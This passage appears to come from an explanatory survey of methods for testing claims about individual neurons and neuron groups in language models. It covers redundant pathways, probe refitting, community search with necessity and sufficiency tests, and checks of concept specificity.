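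For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons and each changed the answer. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could therefore easily have taken it for the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, and argues that it lets incompatible explanations pass the same tests.

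Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passes most of the usual checks but carries no visible information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had no effect, because their activations are almost the same on every question. The model needs these neurons at their usual level, but their activations don't indicate which capital is right. Swapping in activations from similar inputs can detect this, unlike a random control.

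An ablation can remove one copy of a piece of information and leave other copies in the network. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted from a network's activations the direction that a probe used to read a quantity, such as the nesting depth of a sequence of brackets. A new probe trained on the remaining activations read the quantity as well as before. The simplest case is a network that writes the same label into two coordinates. Deleting one coordinate leaves the label in the other, but the output may collapse or stay the same, depending on which coordinate the later layers read.

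Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. The same check applies when ablating neurons. If a new probe can still recover the property afterward, the change in output doesn't show whether the network needs that property.

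### Groups of neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues, who found the six "an" neurons, built tests of necessity and sufficiency into a search for groups that nobody had specified in advance. They used ten million prompts and worked in four steps:

1. For each prompt, list the five neurons in every layer with the highest gradient-times-activation scores.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons is on the lists for the same prompt, and compare this with the number expected by chance.
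3. Link the pairs that occur together unusually often, and let a standard algorithm divide the resulting graph into tightly linked groups, which the team calls communities.
4. Test the communities on another ten million prompts.

The comparison in step 2 prevents neurons that are on many lists from being linked to every other neuron. Suppose two neurons are each on the lists for 1% of the prompts. By chance, they would appear together on about 1,000 of the ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together on 1,300, the excess is about 9.5 standard deviations, which is above the cut-off of 8.

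The tests use the KL divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities and those after an intervention. For a community and a set of the layers it spans, a prompt has to pass all three:

- Necessity: silencing the community in these layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: silencing all the MLP neurons in these layers also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: silencing all of them except the community changes it by at most 0.2.

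Without the test of layer necessity, any community would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. In the last two tests, a few neurons that score highly on more than 20% of prompts stay switched on.

On prompts that end in "an", silencing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. This is strong evidence that these neurons account for nearly all of the layers' contribution to the prediction.

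Silencing all six neurons together shows much less about each one than about the group. The average divergence was 4.56 with all six off, but only 0.68 with the strongest left on, so this neuron alone prevents most of the divergence. Yet silencing it while keeping the other five hardly changed the prediction, so the others can compensate for its loss. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, has no such backup, and silencing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

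Of the held-out prompts, 10.3% had a community of at most 128 neurons that passed the tests in at least one layer. Requiring at least four layers lowered the share to 8.7%, and requiring 12 lowered it to 3.3%. Many of the communities complete common phrases, such as "each other". Of the communities the team classified, 2.9% deal with grammar, but these account for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explain.

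The team tried different communities and sets of layers on each prompt, which gave it many chances to pass, so they also shuffled neurons between communities within each layer as a control. In a smaller comparison, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The grouping matters, though some of the coverage may come from single powerful neurons that would pass the tests in almost any community.

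A community is also sufficient only within the chosen layers, since attention and all the other layers keep working normally. The tests change activations only at the last token. A community that passes them is therefore one part of the computation, not a complete circuit like the small ones for subject-verb agreement.

### Whether a neuron represents a concept

A claim that a neuron represents something needs evidence about its inputs as well as its effects. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures how neurons in a code model respond to elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, with three sets of automatically generated programs. The first contains "for" loops. The second contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment. The third is ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron's activation normally varies. The score is

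score = (average activation on loops − average activation on "for" elsewhere) / normal spread

If a neuron averages 3 on loops and 1 on the word outside loops, and its normal spread is 0.5, it scores 4. Wilam generates the programs twice to see how much the scores vary, and shuffles the labels of the first two sets to see what scores would appear without a real difference.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) checks whether the neurons that respond to the name of a person or organisation also respond to its aliases, acronyms, misspellings and equivalents in other languages. For instance, a neuron for the United Nations should also respond to "UN" and the French "ONU". The paper finds such compact neurons for some names but not all.

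*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. In its example, a probe on an untrained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. If a method finds a "sentiment neuron" in such a network, the finding reflects the words in the reviews or the method, not anything the network learned.

The neuron's effects should also be specific. It helps to test both whether the neuron mainly affects one kind of task and whether other neurons affect that kind of task less. Language neurons mainly affect language tasks, but this could be because language tasks are easier to disrupt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* rules this out for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation of the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, compared with 19.6 points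 for the language neurons.

A neuron can pass all of these checks and still represent something broader than its name suggests. For example, a neuron that responds to every statement that opens an indented block of code would score highly as a "for" loop neuron, because it would respond to "for" loops and ignore the word "for" in a comment. To tell whether a neuron is specific to "for" loops, the researcher has to measure it on other statements that open a block, such as "while" and "if".
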